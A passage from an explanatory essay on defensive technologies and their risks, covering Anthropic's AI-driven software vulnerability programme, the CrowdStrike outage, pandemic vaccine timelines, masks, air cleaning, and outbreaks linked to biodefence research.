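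Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a ledger with a dated, coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later publishes the finding, outsiders can confirm that the description matches the fingerprint. Until then, they cannot judge whether the finding is a serious flaw, a trivial one or a mistake. In November the ledger had only 7,349 entries, against 37,966 possible flaws, so most findings had no fingerprint and Schneier's objection still applies to them.

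Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has checked the ledger several times. In November the ledger listed 217 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629. Between early September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only after a waiting period, but the gap makes the headline figure hard to verify. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

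Two of VulnCheck's criticisms are less convincing. The company treats a rise in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 as a sign that others found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck also concludes that the danger was exaggerated because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, one of them the flaw in Ghost. That rate, 0.45%, is not far from Rapid7's 0.8%, and a programme that gets flaws fixed before attackers find them should have a low rate.

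There is better evidence that discovery has sped up generally. The research organisation Epoch AI examined flaws reported by 21 major software organisations and attributes at least some of a recent spike to easier discovery. OpenAI runs a programme similar to Glasswing, called Daybreak. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlaps mean that attackers with good models could find some of the same flaws.

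In October Anthropic said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners and that Anthropic thinks the true total is much higher. The figure does not show how many of the flaws the partners have repaired.

Even by Anthropic's own figures, flaws are fixed far more slowly than they are found. From 22 May to 2 November, its models found about 91 possible flaws a day in open-source software. Anthropic reported about 21 a day, and maintainers patched about three. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. Some programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws have also closed because they received too many reports, many of them poor ones generated by AI.

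Companies repairing their own code have done better than open-source volunteers. In three weeks, users of a Claude tool for businesses patched more than 2,100 flaws. They could change the code themselves, whereas a volunteer has to understand a stranger's report, check it and write a fix that will not break other people's software. Funding maintainers might therefore improve open-source security more than building a better model for finding flaws. Anthropic has begun to support a project that helps maintainers sort through reports.

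Flaws that have been found but not fixed also add risk. Anthropic now has a list of tens of thousands of possible flaws that it has not yet reported. Many may be false or trivial, but anyone who stole the list would learn of real flaws that have no patches.

### Investment helps attackers first

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that more effort on both sides should eventually favour defenders. Murphy and Stone (2025) summarise their reasoning in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both sides have searched only a little, they have probably found different flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more ways in. But a program that doesn't change contains a finite number of flaws, so if both sides keep searching, the defender eventually finds nearly all of them and the attacker has nothing left to use.

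A simplified model shows the reversal. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side independently finds a share *p* of them. The attacker can use a flaw that it has found and the defender has not, so the average number of usable flaws is

20 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

This rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls to zero. If the defender's users install only half of the fixes, the average becomes 20 × *p* × (1 − 0.5*p*), which never falls as *p* rises. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

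| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, all fixes installed | Chance of at least one usable flaw, all fixes installed | Usable flaws, half the fixes installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% | 10 |

If the attacker and defender each find 90% of a program's flaws, the defender is no safer than if each finds 10%. Only a nearly complete search makes the program safe. More generally, if users install a share *s* of the fixes, better tools for finding flaws make them safer only once each side finds more than 1/(2*s*) of the flaws. For users who install half the fixes or fewer, that point never comes, and better tools only make them less safe.

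Many organisations may be in that position. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", with old software, few security staff and slow updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such firms have often escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and preferred richer targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks so cheap that these firms lose that protection. Attackers already go after small targets when they can attack hundreds in the same way, as the many small blogs among the hacked Ghost sites show.

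The assumption that a program doesn't change is also doubtful. Developers keep adding features, which bring new flaws, and even a patch can introduce one. But some attacks need several flaws, so repairing one of them can stop the attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Lohn concludes that AI will help each side in some ways and that no single answer covers them all.

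Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is convincing for a company such as Google, which can search its code thoroughly and repair it before release. Murphy and Stone mention a flaw in the database software SQLite that Google found with AI. SQLite's developers fixed it before the affected version came out, so users didn't have to install anything. For everyone else, the result depends on getting fixes installed, and the obvious way to do that is automatically.

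### The CrowdStrike outage

Automatic updates let one company change millions of computers at once, so a mistake can spread as fast as a fix. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on business computers. Windows machines that installed the update crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many of the disabled machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

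CrowdStrike later explained that part of the program had tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20. The company's automatic checks had missed the mistake, and it had sent the update to all its customers without trying it on a small group first. Falcon needs deep access to a computer to detect intruders, which let a small mistake stop the whole machine. It also needs frequent updates to recognise new attacks, and because these go out quickly, the mistake spread around the world.

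A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those machines and paused, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A pause of a day or two matters little for ordinary patches, which organisations take a median of 43 days to install fully. The same pause is riskier for updates like CrowdStrike's, which often respond to attacks already in progress. Lohn counts the defender's need for reliability among the attacker's advantages. An attacker whose software crashes one computer can try another, but a hospital can't risk crashing the computers it depends on.

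The outage is a clear case of added risk, since the machines would have kept working that day without Falcon. But it only weakly supports Joy's claim that defences are at least as dangerous as the threat, because technicians could reverse most of the damage and nobody knows how many attacks Falcon had prevented on the same machines.

### Protection against flaws nobody has found

Some measures reduce the danger from a flaw before anyone knows it exists. One is to write software in a language that prevents common mistakes. In older languages such as C, a program can read or write memory it should not touch. Memory-safe languages such as Rust block most of these errors. Of the 95 catalogued flaws listed on Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November, 65 were labelled as memory errors of this kind.

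That share probably overstates the benefit for software in general, because the list includes many older programs written in C. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent other kinds of flaw. Ghost, for example, is written in JavaScript, which is memory-safe, but its flaw had nothing to do with memory. Rewriting old programs would take years and introduce new mistakes, so it is easier to start with new code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of the flaws in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers had switched to memory-safe languages for new code.

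A quicker measure is to reduce how much code strangers can reach. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 projects. In 94 cases, a combination of settings switched off a protection without any warning to the administrator. One such combination had been in the software for 21 years.

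The same work covered OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to distant computers. People who had not logged in could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a post-quantum signature method, even if the administrator had disabled it. Preparing for quantum computers had thus made the program more exposed to ordinary attacks. The developers' first correction left two gaps, but a later version reduced the amount of code that people could reach without logging in by about a fifth. As Anthropic argues in TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, putting code out of reach lowers the risk from all its unknown flaws at once, including any that attackers are already using. The flaws remain, however, and may still endanger anyone who turns the feature on.

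Organisations can also divide their networks. If a hospital keeps its scanners on a separate network from its email, an attacker who breaks into the email system cannot easily reach the scanners. This limits the damage whichever flaw the attacker used to get into the email system. But the routers and other devices that separate networks run software too, and Google Cloud reports that espionage groups target such equipment because it often lacks the monitoring that ordinary computers have. Separation therefore depends heavily on patching these few devices promptly.

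Backups and practised recovery help after every other measure has failed. They are the clearest form of resilience in computing, because a hospital that can rebuild its computers quickly can recover from an attack, a fire or a faulty update. Practice matters as much as the copies. After the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, many organisations still had all their data but needed people who could get to thousands of machines and knew how to restart them.

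In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. An organisation with good backups can refuse to pay, so criminals have reason to attack the backups too. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes a shift towards "Recovery Denial", in which criminals try to prevent the victim from restoring its systems. If a backup is on the same network, the organisation can lose it in the same break-in. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protective measures. An offline copy avoids this problem but is less up to date. Backups also do not help patients whose records the criminals have already copied.

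## Vaccines and general protection against a new pandemic

Like a software patch, a vaccine usually has to be designed against a known threat, and it protects people only after they receive it. It is therefore a specific defence, and a vaccine for a new disease has to be made after the disease appears. Masks, air filters and germ-killing lamps are general defences. They work in much the same way against any airborne germ, including one nobody has seen before, so they can be ready before a pandemic starts. But they stop only some infections, while a good vaccine can prevent most deaths.

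### From genome to vaccine in 326 days

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech received the first emergency authorisation from a strict regulator 326 days later, according to *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Two more received authorisation within a year of the genome's publication, but the slowest in CEPI's comparison took 706 days.

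New vaccines usually take many years to develop, but the COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months, partly because researchers had already done much of the work. The coronavirus enters cells using its spike protein, which changes shape as it does so. A vaccine works best if it teaches the immune system to recognise the earlier shape. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had already found that changing two building blocks of its spike protein locks the protein in that shape. Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna both used this design, as *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* explains.

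Both companies also used mRNA, a technology scientists had been developing for decades. An mRNA vaccine contains tiny droplets of fat that carry instructions for making the spike protein, and the recipient's own cells make it. To target a new virus, a company changes the instructions and keeps almost everything else the same. It can design the vaccine from the genome without handling the virus, which reduces the risk of laboratory accidents. Moderna and its government partners settled on their instructions two days after the genome came out, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 65 days after publication.

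Most of the remaining time went into testing. Developers saved much of the time by carrying out steps simultaneously. They combined trial phases that usually follow one another, regulators reviewed data as it came in, and companies started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes public concern that this speed came from cutting corners. In the final trials, the two mRNA vaccines prevented 95% and 94.1% of cases of disease.

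Some delays were avoidable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring the regulator to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

COVID-19 had killed about 1.6 million people by the time the first vaccine was authorised. CEPI's Melanie Saville told Healio (2022) that the death toll on day 100 had been about 200,000.

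### A year to reach half the world

The first person outside a trial received a COVID-19 vaccine dose on 8 December 2020. A year later, 55.9% of the world's population had received at least one dose and 45.5% had received two (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*). It took about 23 months from the publication of the genome to give half the world's population some protection, and distribution took more of that time than development did. In the countries the study modelled, 68.8% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated by then, compared with 3.6% in low-income countries.

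Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in that first year, or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate is 14.4 million if they count only officially reported COVID-19 deaths, which miss many people in countries with poor records. They fitted a model of the epidemic to the deaths in each of 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. In the second run, people mix as much as they did in 2021. Without vaccines they would probably have stayed at home more as deaths rose, so the real number of lives saved may be lower. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* uses a separate model and estimates that vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in 12 countries by mid-November 2021.

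Faster distribution would have saved more people. COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to cover 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization wanted 40% in every country. Vaccines prevented about 180,000 deaths in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues calculate that meeting the COVAX target would have prevented about 80,000 more (45%), and meeting the WHO target about 200,000 more (111%).

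*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* gives larger figures for a more ambitious scenario. It models the early months of vaccination in 20 lower-income countries and estimates that vaccinating people as fast as some rich countries did would have prevented more than half of the deaths. Receiving the same number of doses earlier would have prevented between 6% and 50%, depending on the country.

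Earlier vaccination could have prevented far more deaths in some places than in others. In Rio de Janeiro, more than 28,000 people had already died when vaccination began. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* estimates that starting 30 days sooner and vaccinating about 25% faster could have prevented almost 32,000 of the deaths that followed, or about 45%. For Australia, *Assessing the impact of Australia’s mass vaccination campaigns* finds that vaccinating everyone by the end of July 2021 would have prevented only about 440 deaths, or 13%.

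One reason is that Australia had kept most of the virus out with closed borders and quarantine, so few people were dying while the country waited. Protection from an early dose would also have faded before the Omicron variant arrived. A month's delay in vaccination therefore does far less harm if other measures are already containing the disease.

### Paying for vaccines that might fail

In early 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. If governments had waited for trial results before paying for factories, people would have waited months longer for doses. If building a factory and running a trial each take six months, doing both at once provides the first large supply after six months instead of a year. However, some factories will then be built for vaccines that fail.

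Companies have too little reason to take that gamble by themselves. A manufacturer earns roughly the same from selling a billion doses over three years from a small factory as over six months from a large one, but getting the doses sooner is worth far more to everyone else. Castillo and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Science* that capacity for an extra billion courses of vaccine a year would bring benefits of $576 to $989 per course, when buyers were paying $6 to $40.

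Ahuja, Athey, Kremer and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, concluded that governments that want vaccines quickly should pay for manufacturing capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure. They also wanted to keep some rewards for speed, since a company that gets paid whatever happens may not hurry. They found that the best number and mix of vaccines for a government to back depends on the country.

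To see why, suppose each candidate independently has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one of *n* candidates succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Suppose also that a working vaccine is worth $1 trillion to a large country and that backing each candidate, including its factory, costs $5 billion.

| Candidates backed | Chance that at least one works | What the last one adds to that chance | Value of that addition |
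|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 points | $200 billion |
| 5 | 67% | 8.2 points | $82 billion |
| 10 | 89% | 2.7 points | $27 billion |
| 17 | 97.7% | 0.56 points | $5.6 billion |
| 20 | 98.8% | 0.29 points | $2.9 billion |

The country should back 17 candidates, even though it expects 13 or 14 of them to fail. A small country that values a vaccine at $10 billion should not back even one candidate on its own, since the first would be worth only $2 billion to it. A hundred such countries acting together would be in the same position as the large one, which is a strong argument for buying through a common fund. Extra candidates are also worth more than the example suggests, because a second or third success increases the supply of doses.

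However, the 89% for ten candidates holds only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that all ten use the same approach, and that approach has a 50% chance of being workable. If it is, each candidate has a 40% chance of success. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or just under 50%. Adding an eleventh candidate of the same type would hardly help, so governments need to back different technologies as well as different companies.

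The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six main candidates, two from each of three technologies. Its two mRNA vaccines succeeded first, while a protein vaccine from Sanofi and GSK was late because an early version produced too weak a response in older people. But another mRNA vaccine, from the German company CureVac, was only 48% effective in its main trial. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine, but its developers abandoned it in December 2020 because it caused false positives on recipients' HIV tests.

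### The 100 Days Mission

After COVID-19, CEPI proposed a goal of having a vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic germ. The G7 and G20 governments endorsed this goal in 2021, and the wider 100 Days Mission now also covers tests and treatments. CEPI estimates that developers who already had experience with a related virus could have a vaccine ready in 250 to 300 days by combining the best methods of 2020. Getting to 100 days requires doing more of the work before the outbreak.

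| Stage | Time | What happens | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | About 5 weeks | Developers change a prototype vaccine to match the new virus and make the first batches | Prototypes for each dangerous family of viruses, and factories ready to switch over |
| Test | About 8 weeks | Volunteers receive the vaccine in a quickly expanding trial | Trial sites with agreed procedures, and early signs in the blood that reveal protection |
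| Authorise | About 1 week | Regulators allow its use in the people at highest risk | Agreement on how much evidence is enough |

The plan also requires laboratories around the world that can identify a new virus quickly.

The 100-day plan saves the most time by changing the evidence regulators need before they first authorise a vaccine. In an ordinary final-stage trial, researchers wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers fall ill to show that the vaccine works. Under the plan, regulators would first authorise a vaccine because it produces a strong immune response, and researchers would find out afterwards how many cases it prevents. This approach is adaptive, because regulators would widen or withdraw the authorisation as results came in. It also adds risk, and CEPI says it should be attempted only with the right safeguards.

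In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu that never spread widely. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government stopped the campaign. That risk would be acceptable during a deadly pandemic, but it was too high when there was no pandemic. A 100-day vaccine would often involve the same gamble, because officials would have to decide before they knew how far the disease would spread. Vaccinating the people at highest risk first makes the gamble more reasonable, because they have the most to gain.

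allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future* cites an estimate that more than 8 million people would have survived if COVID-19 vaccines had been available in 100 days. CEPI published this figure while asking for money, and it depends on distribution as well as development. If the rollout had still taken a year to reach half of humanity, half the world would have had some protection after about 15 months instead of 23. That would have been a large improvement, but one that left most people exposed for over a year.

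### Where the mission stood in 2026

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines are further ahead than tests or treatments. Vaccines against MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah virus moved into mid-stage trials in 2025, and CEPI's projects covered 13 virus families. But late-stage development lacked money, especially for diseases that were not spreading at the time, and emergency response networks had had little practice.

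An epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows the danger of leaving vaccine development unfinished. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus, and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September. There was no licensed vaccine, although scientists had known of the virus since 2007 and regulators had approved a vaccine against its better-known relative in 2019. In a speech about the epidemic, a British ambassador said that her country was supporting five vaccine candidates through CEPI (*UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI*, 2026). These candidates should have gone through early trials before the outbreak.

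In the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), Jimmy Rosen, who runs an antiviral research initiative, calls preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem". The case of Bundibugyo supports his claim, but researchers still have scientific problems to solve, such as finding early signs of protection that regulators can trust.

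CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 would cost $3.6 billion, or about $0.7 billion a year, according to *CEPI Unveils Five-Year Strategy to Strengthen Global Pandemic Preparedness, Seeks $2.5bn Investment* (Ehigiator, 2026). Average pandemic losses are far larger, at more than $700 billion a year according to research cited by CEPI. By February 2026, CEPI had secured $1.1 billion for the plan (Ehigiator, 2026). In September, Norway and Britain pledged another $240 million in total (CEPI, 2026), which left most of the $2.5 billion gap unfilled.

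### The American cuts to mRNA research

The mission depends heavily on a few funders. In the 2024 financial year, industry spent $342 million less on vaccine research, and total funding stayed fairly stable only because BARDA, the American agency for emergency medicines and vaccines, spent $382 million more. But in May 2025 the United States cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases. In August HHS, the US health department, announced that BARDA would start no new mRNA vaccine projects and would wind down 22 investments worth nearly $500 million, though a few late-stage contracts could finish.

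COVID-19 vaccines averted millions of deaths, many of them through mRNA vaccines, although protection against infection faded, especially once new variants appeared. This record and the trial results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, that the data showed mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. HHS preferred "whole-virus" vaccines, which contain a complete virus that can no longer cause disease. Making them generally requires growing large quantities of virus first, so they lack much of the speed of mRNA vaccines and one of their safety advantages.

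Marty Makary, who then headed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had a more plausible argument. In BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026), he says he believes in the technology, but that companies that made more than $50 billion from it "can fund their own research". They have the money, but they earned it from a pandemic that had already happened, and a vaccine prototype for a virus that may never spread has no customers. Moderna's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed official opposition to immunisation. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) cites $54 million from CEPI as an example of others filling the gap, but that is about 7% of the cancelled Moderna contract.

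The cuts could matter most for influenza. Manufacturers still make most flu vaccine by growing the virus in chicken eggs, which takes months and limits how much they can produce in an emergency. Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, called the August decision one of the worst he had seen in 50 years of preparedness work.

The technology has survived. The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the cuts, as BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back* (2026) reports. An annual flu vaccine could keep factories running and staff in practice, which is part of what the 100 Days Mission needs, but it does not pay for prototype vaccines against viruses for which there is no market.

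### Masks

General defences can protect people before any vaccine exists. Masks filter out some of the particles that infected people breathe out and that others breathe in. How well a mask works depends on its material and its fit, because air leaks around loose edges. A well-fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch, while a loose surgical mask filters out far fewer.

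The largest trial of masks covered about 340,000 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) gave out free masks in half of the villages and encouraged people to wear them, which raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9% overall and about 11% in villages that received surgical masks. The result for cloth masks was unclear. The trial measured the effect of promoting masks, and it probably understates what full use would achieve because most people still went without one.

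The result is also fragile. In a reanalysis, Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022) pointed out that there were 1,086 infections in the mask villages and 1,106 in the others. Most of the reported benefit comes from the mask villages having more participants, and the staff who recruited them knew which villages had been assigned masks. In Norway, Solberg and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 4,600 adults either to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks or to go without. Of those told to wear them, 8.9% reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others. But people knew whether they had worn a mask, which may have affected what they reported. Together, the trials suggest a modest benefit from ordinary masks but provide little evidence about well-fitted respirators in a severe pandemic, when people would have much stronger reasons to wear them.

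Masks have few hazards. They make conversation harder, particularly for deaf people, and a rush to buy them can leave hospitals short of masks. The more serious worry is that they make people less careful, but the Bangladeshi villagers who received masks kept further apart than those who didn't.

### Cleaner air and far-UVC light

An infected person in a closed room gradually fills it with virus. Ventilation replaces the air, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet light disables airborne germs. Engineers measure all three in air changes per hour. If the air is well mixed and an infected person stays in the room, the amount of virus in the air is roughly inversely proportional to this rate, so raising it from two to six cuts the amount by two thirds. People standing face to face benefit much less, because they breathe each other's air before it reaches the filter.

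Researchers have shown convincingly that filters and ultraviolet lamps clean the air. At Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, Conway Morris and colleagues found the coronavirus in the air of a COVID-19 ward on all five days they tested before switching on an air filter, and on none of the five days they tested while it ran. In a hospital in Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to groups of guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals breathing untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5% of those breathing air from the ward while ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling were on.

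It has been much harder to show that cleaning the air makes people fall ill less often. A randomised trial of room filters in three Australian aged-care homes, published in 2024, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections overall. A trial of ultraviolet lamps in four South Australian homes (Shoubridge and colleagues, 2025) found roughly a tenth fewer infections, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike caged guinea pigs, which breathe only the treated air, care-home residents eat with others and get help from staff at close range. A large reduction in infections would probably require cleaning the air in most of the places where people meet.

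Conventional ultraviolet lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim them above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps produce a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometres, which hardly penetrates the dead outer layer of the skin or the surface of the eye. They can therefore shine on a whole occupied room, including the air between two people talking. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber with three air changes per hour. Five far-UVC lamps reduced the bacteria in the air by 98.4%, equivalent to another 184 air changes per hour, far more than a fan could achieve. But the experiment measured live bacteria, not infections in people, and the lamps were brighter than some safety guidelines allow.

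Unlike filters, far-UVC lamps produce ozone, because their light splits oxygen molecules. Ozone irritates the lungs and reacts with vapours from cleaning products and furniture to form fine particles and other pollutants. Peng and colleagues (2023) measured the ozone from such lamps and concluded that it could be a health concern, especially in poorly ventilated rooms. The lamps would also be most useful against germs in those rooms. Owners can reduce the problem by ventilating, using fewer lamps, adding carbon filters or leaving the lamps off until an outbreak. Scientists also know less about the effects on skin and eyes of many years' exposure than of a few hours'.

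Buildings can have all this equipment before a pandemic begins, but somebody has to pay for it and keep it working.

### Finding a new virus sooner

A doctor can usually test only for diseases that someone already suspects. Sequencing machines can read the genetic material in a sample, which can then be compared with that of known germs. Scientists in China identified the new coronavirus this way from patients' lung fluid, but only after enough people had fallen seriously ill to attract attention. Routinely sequencing sewage or samples from travellers has been proposed as a way to find a new virus before doctors notice a pattern.

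Nobody can test in a trial how well we would detect an unknown pandemic virus, so the best evidence comes from cases where scientists knew which virus they were looking for. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage, although nobody had been paralysed, and health officials offered extra vaccine doses to the city's children. An American programme that tested arriving air passengers reported two new branches of the Omicron variant before anyone else in the country, one by 7 days and the other by 43.

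An unknown virus is harder to find because it makes up a tiny part of sewage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 10 million genetic fragments in a city's sewage comes from a new virus when 1% of residents have caught it in the past week. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a week will see about 100 from the virus. When only 0.01% have caught it, the laboratory will see about one, which could easily be an error. Reading ten times as many fragments lets the laboratory notice the virus when a tenth as many people have it. If infections double every week, the warning comes about 23 days earlier.

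Early detection can also cause harm. Frequent false alarms would lead officials to ignore real ones, and sequencing samples from small groups can reveal private information. Governments may punish the country that raises the alarm. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days. Such bans give other countries a reason not to report new outbreaks.

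### Slowing the spread until a vaccine arrives

The general defences are mainly useful for slowing the spread before a vaccine is ready, though they look weak beside a vaccine that prevents 95% of cases. Infections that double every week grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days (2 to the power of 100/7), compared with about 140-fold if they double every fortnight. In the illustrative table, the outbreak starts with 100 infections and the vaccine arrives either on the mission's schedule or after 250 days, CEPI's lower estimate for existing methods.

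| Infections double every | Infections after 100 days | Infections after 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 million | Growth has stopped because too few people are left to infect |
| 14 days | 14,000 | 24 million |
| 28 days | 1,200 | 49,000 |

On these numbers, slowing the spread so that infections double every four weeks and waiting 250 days for a vaccine leads to far fewer infections than letting them double weekly and having a vaccine in 100 days. Detecting the virus 23 days sooner also helps, because developers can start work when there are a tenth as many infections.

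Slowing the spread this much may take a smaller cut in transmission than it seems. Suppose that each infected person passes the virus on five days later, so there are 20 rounds of infection in 100 days. If a measure cuts transmission by 10% in every round, infections by day 100 fall to 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of what they would have been. In the example with weekly doubling, that is about 240,000 infections instead of 2 million. A cut of about 22% would lengthen the doubling time from a week to a fortnight. Even a 10% cut could be very valuable at the start of a pandemic, though it looks disappointing in a trial lasting a few weeks. The trials of masks and air cleaning leave it uncertain whether either achieves that much.

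Real epidemics don't grow this steadily, because people become cautious when they see others falling ill and relax when cases drop. The most effective ways of slowing COVID-19 were also very disruptive. CEPI notes that 90% of the world's schoolchildren were out of school at the worst point in 2020. Filters and lamps could provide some of the same protection while schools stay open, which may be the best reason to install them in advance.

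How long people can keep up these measures also matters. In the model of 20 lower-income countries, making up for the missing vaccines would have required cutting transmission by 15% to 70% on top of the restrictions already in force. A country might manage the lower figure with masks and cleaner air, but it could hardly sustain the higher one for a year. A vaccine may also never arrive. After more than forty years of research there is still none against HIV, and people have had to rely on testing, condoms and drugs.

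## Pathogen research done for defence

People can install filters and lamps without handling germs, but research on vaccines, drugs and tests often requires live ones. If a germ escapes, or a researcher releases it on purpose, the research can cause the outbreak it was supposed to prevent. Joy predicted this kind of harm from a shield that nobody has built, but biologists can learn from decades of real accidents.

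### Three outbreaks linked to defensive work

Human H1N1 influenza disappeared in 1957, when a different type replaced it. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-east China and soon spread through the Soviet Union and the rest of the world. It mostly infected people under about 20, who had never encountered it. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so this one had almost certainly been stored in a laboratory freezer in between.

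It is less clear how the virus got out. The same review considers a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial most likely. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that many but not all samples were sensitive to temperature, which is typical of viruses weakened for live vaccines. The timing also fits a vaccine trial. The swine flu that prompted the American vaccination campaign of 1976 was also an H1N1 virus, and it had given several countries a reason to work on vaccines. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2005) records that in April 1976 experts meeting at the World Health Organization urged extreme caution because they had heard of plans to test live vaccines made from the swine flu strain. In 2004 the virologist Peter Palese wrote that a Chinese colleague had told him of a trial that exposed several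 thousand military recruits to live H1N1, but this account is second-hand.

The evidence that the virus came from storage is therefore strong, but the evidence that a vaccine trial released it is circumstantial. If a trial did release it, the pandemic resulted from preparations for a different pandemic, which never came. The illness was mild in most young people, and estimates of the death toll vary widely.

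In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in the care of Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, and concluded that he had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from the flask, but that the science alone could not establish their origin. The case against Ivins therefore rests largely on other evidence, such as his long hours alone in the laboratory at night. The link to biodefence is firmer, because the letters contained a strain that biodefence laboratories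 commonly used.

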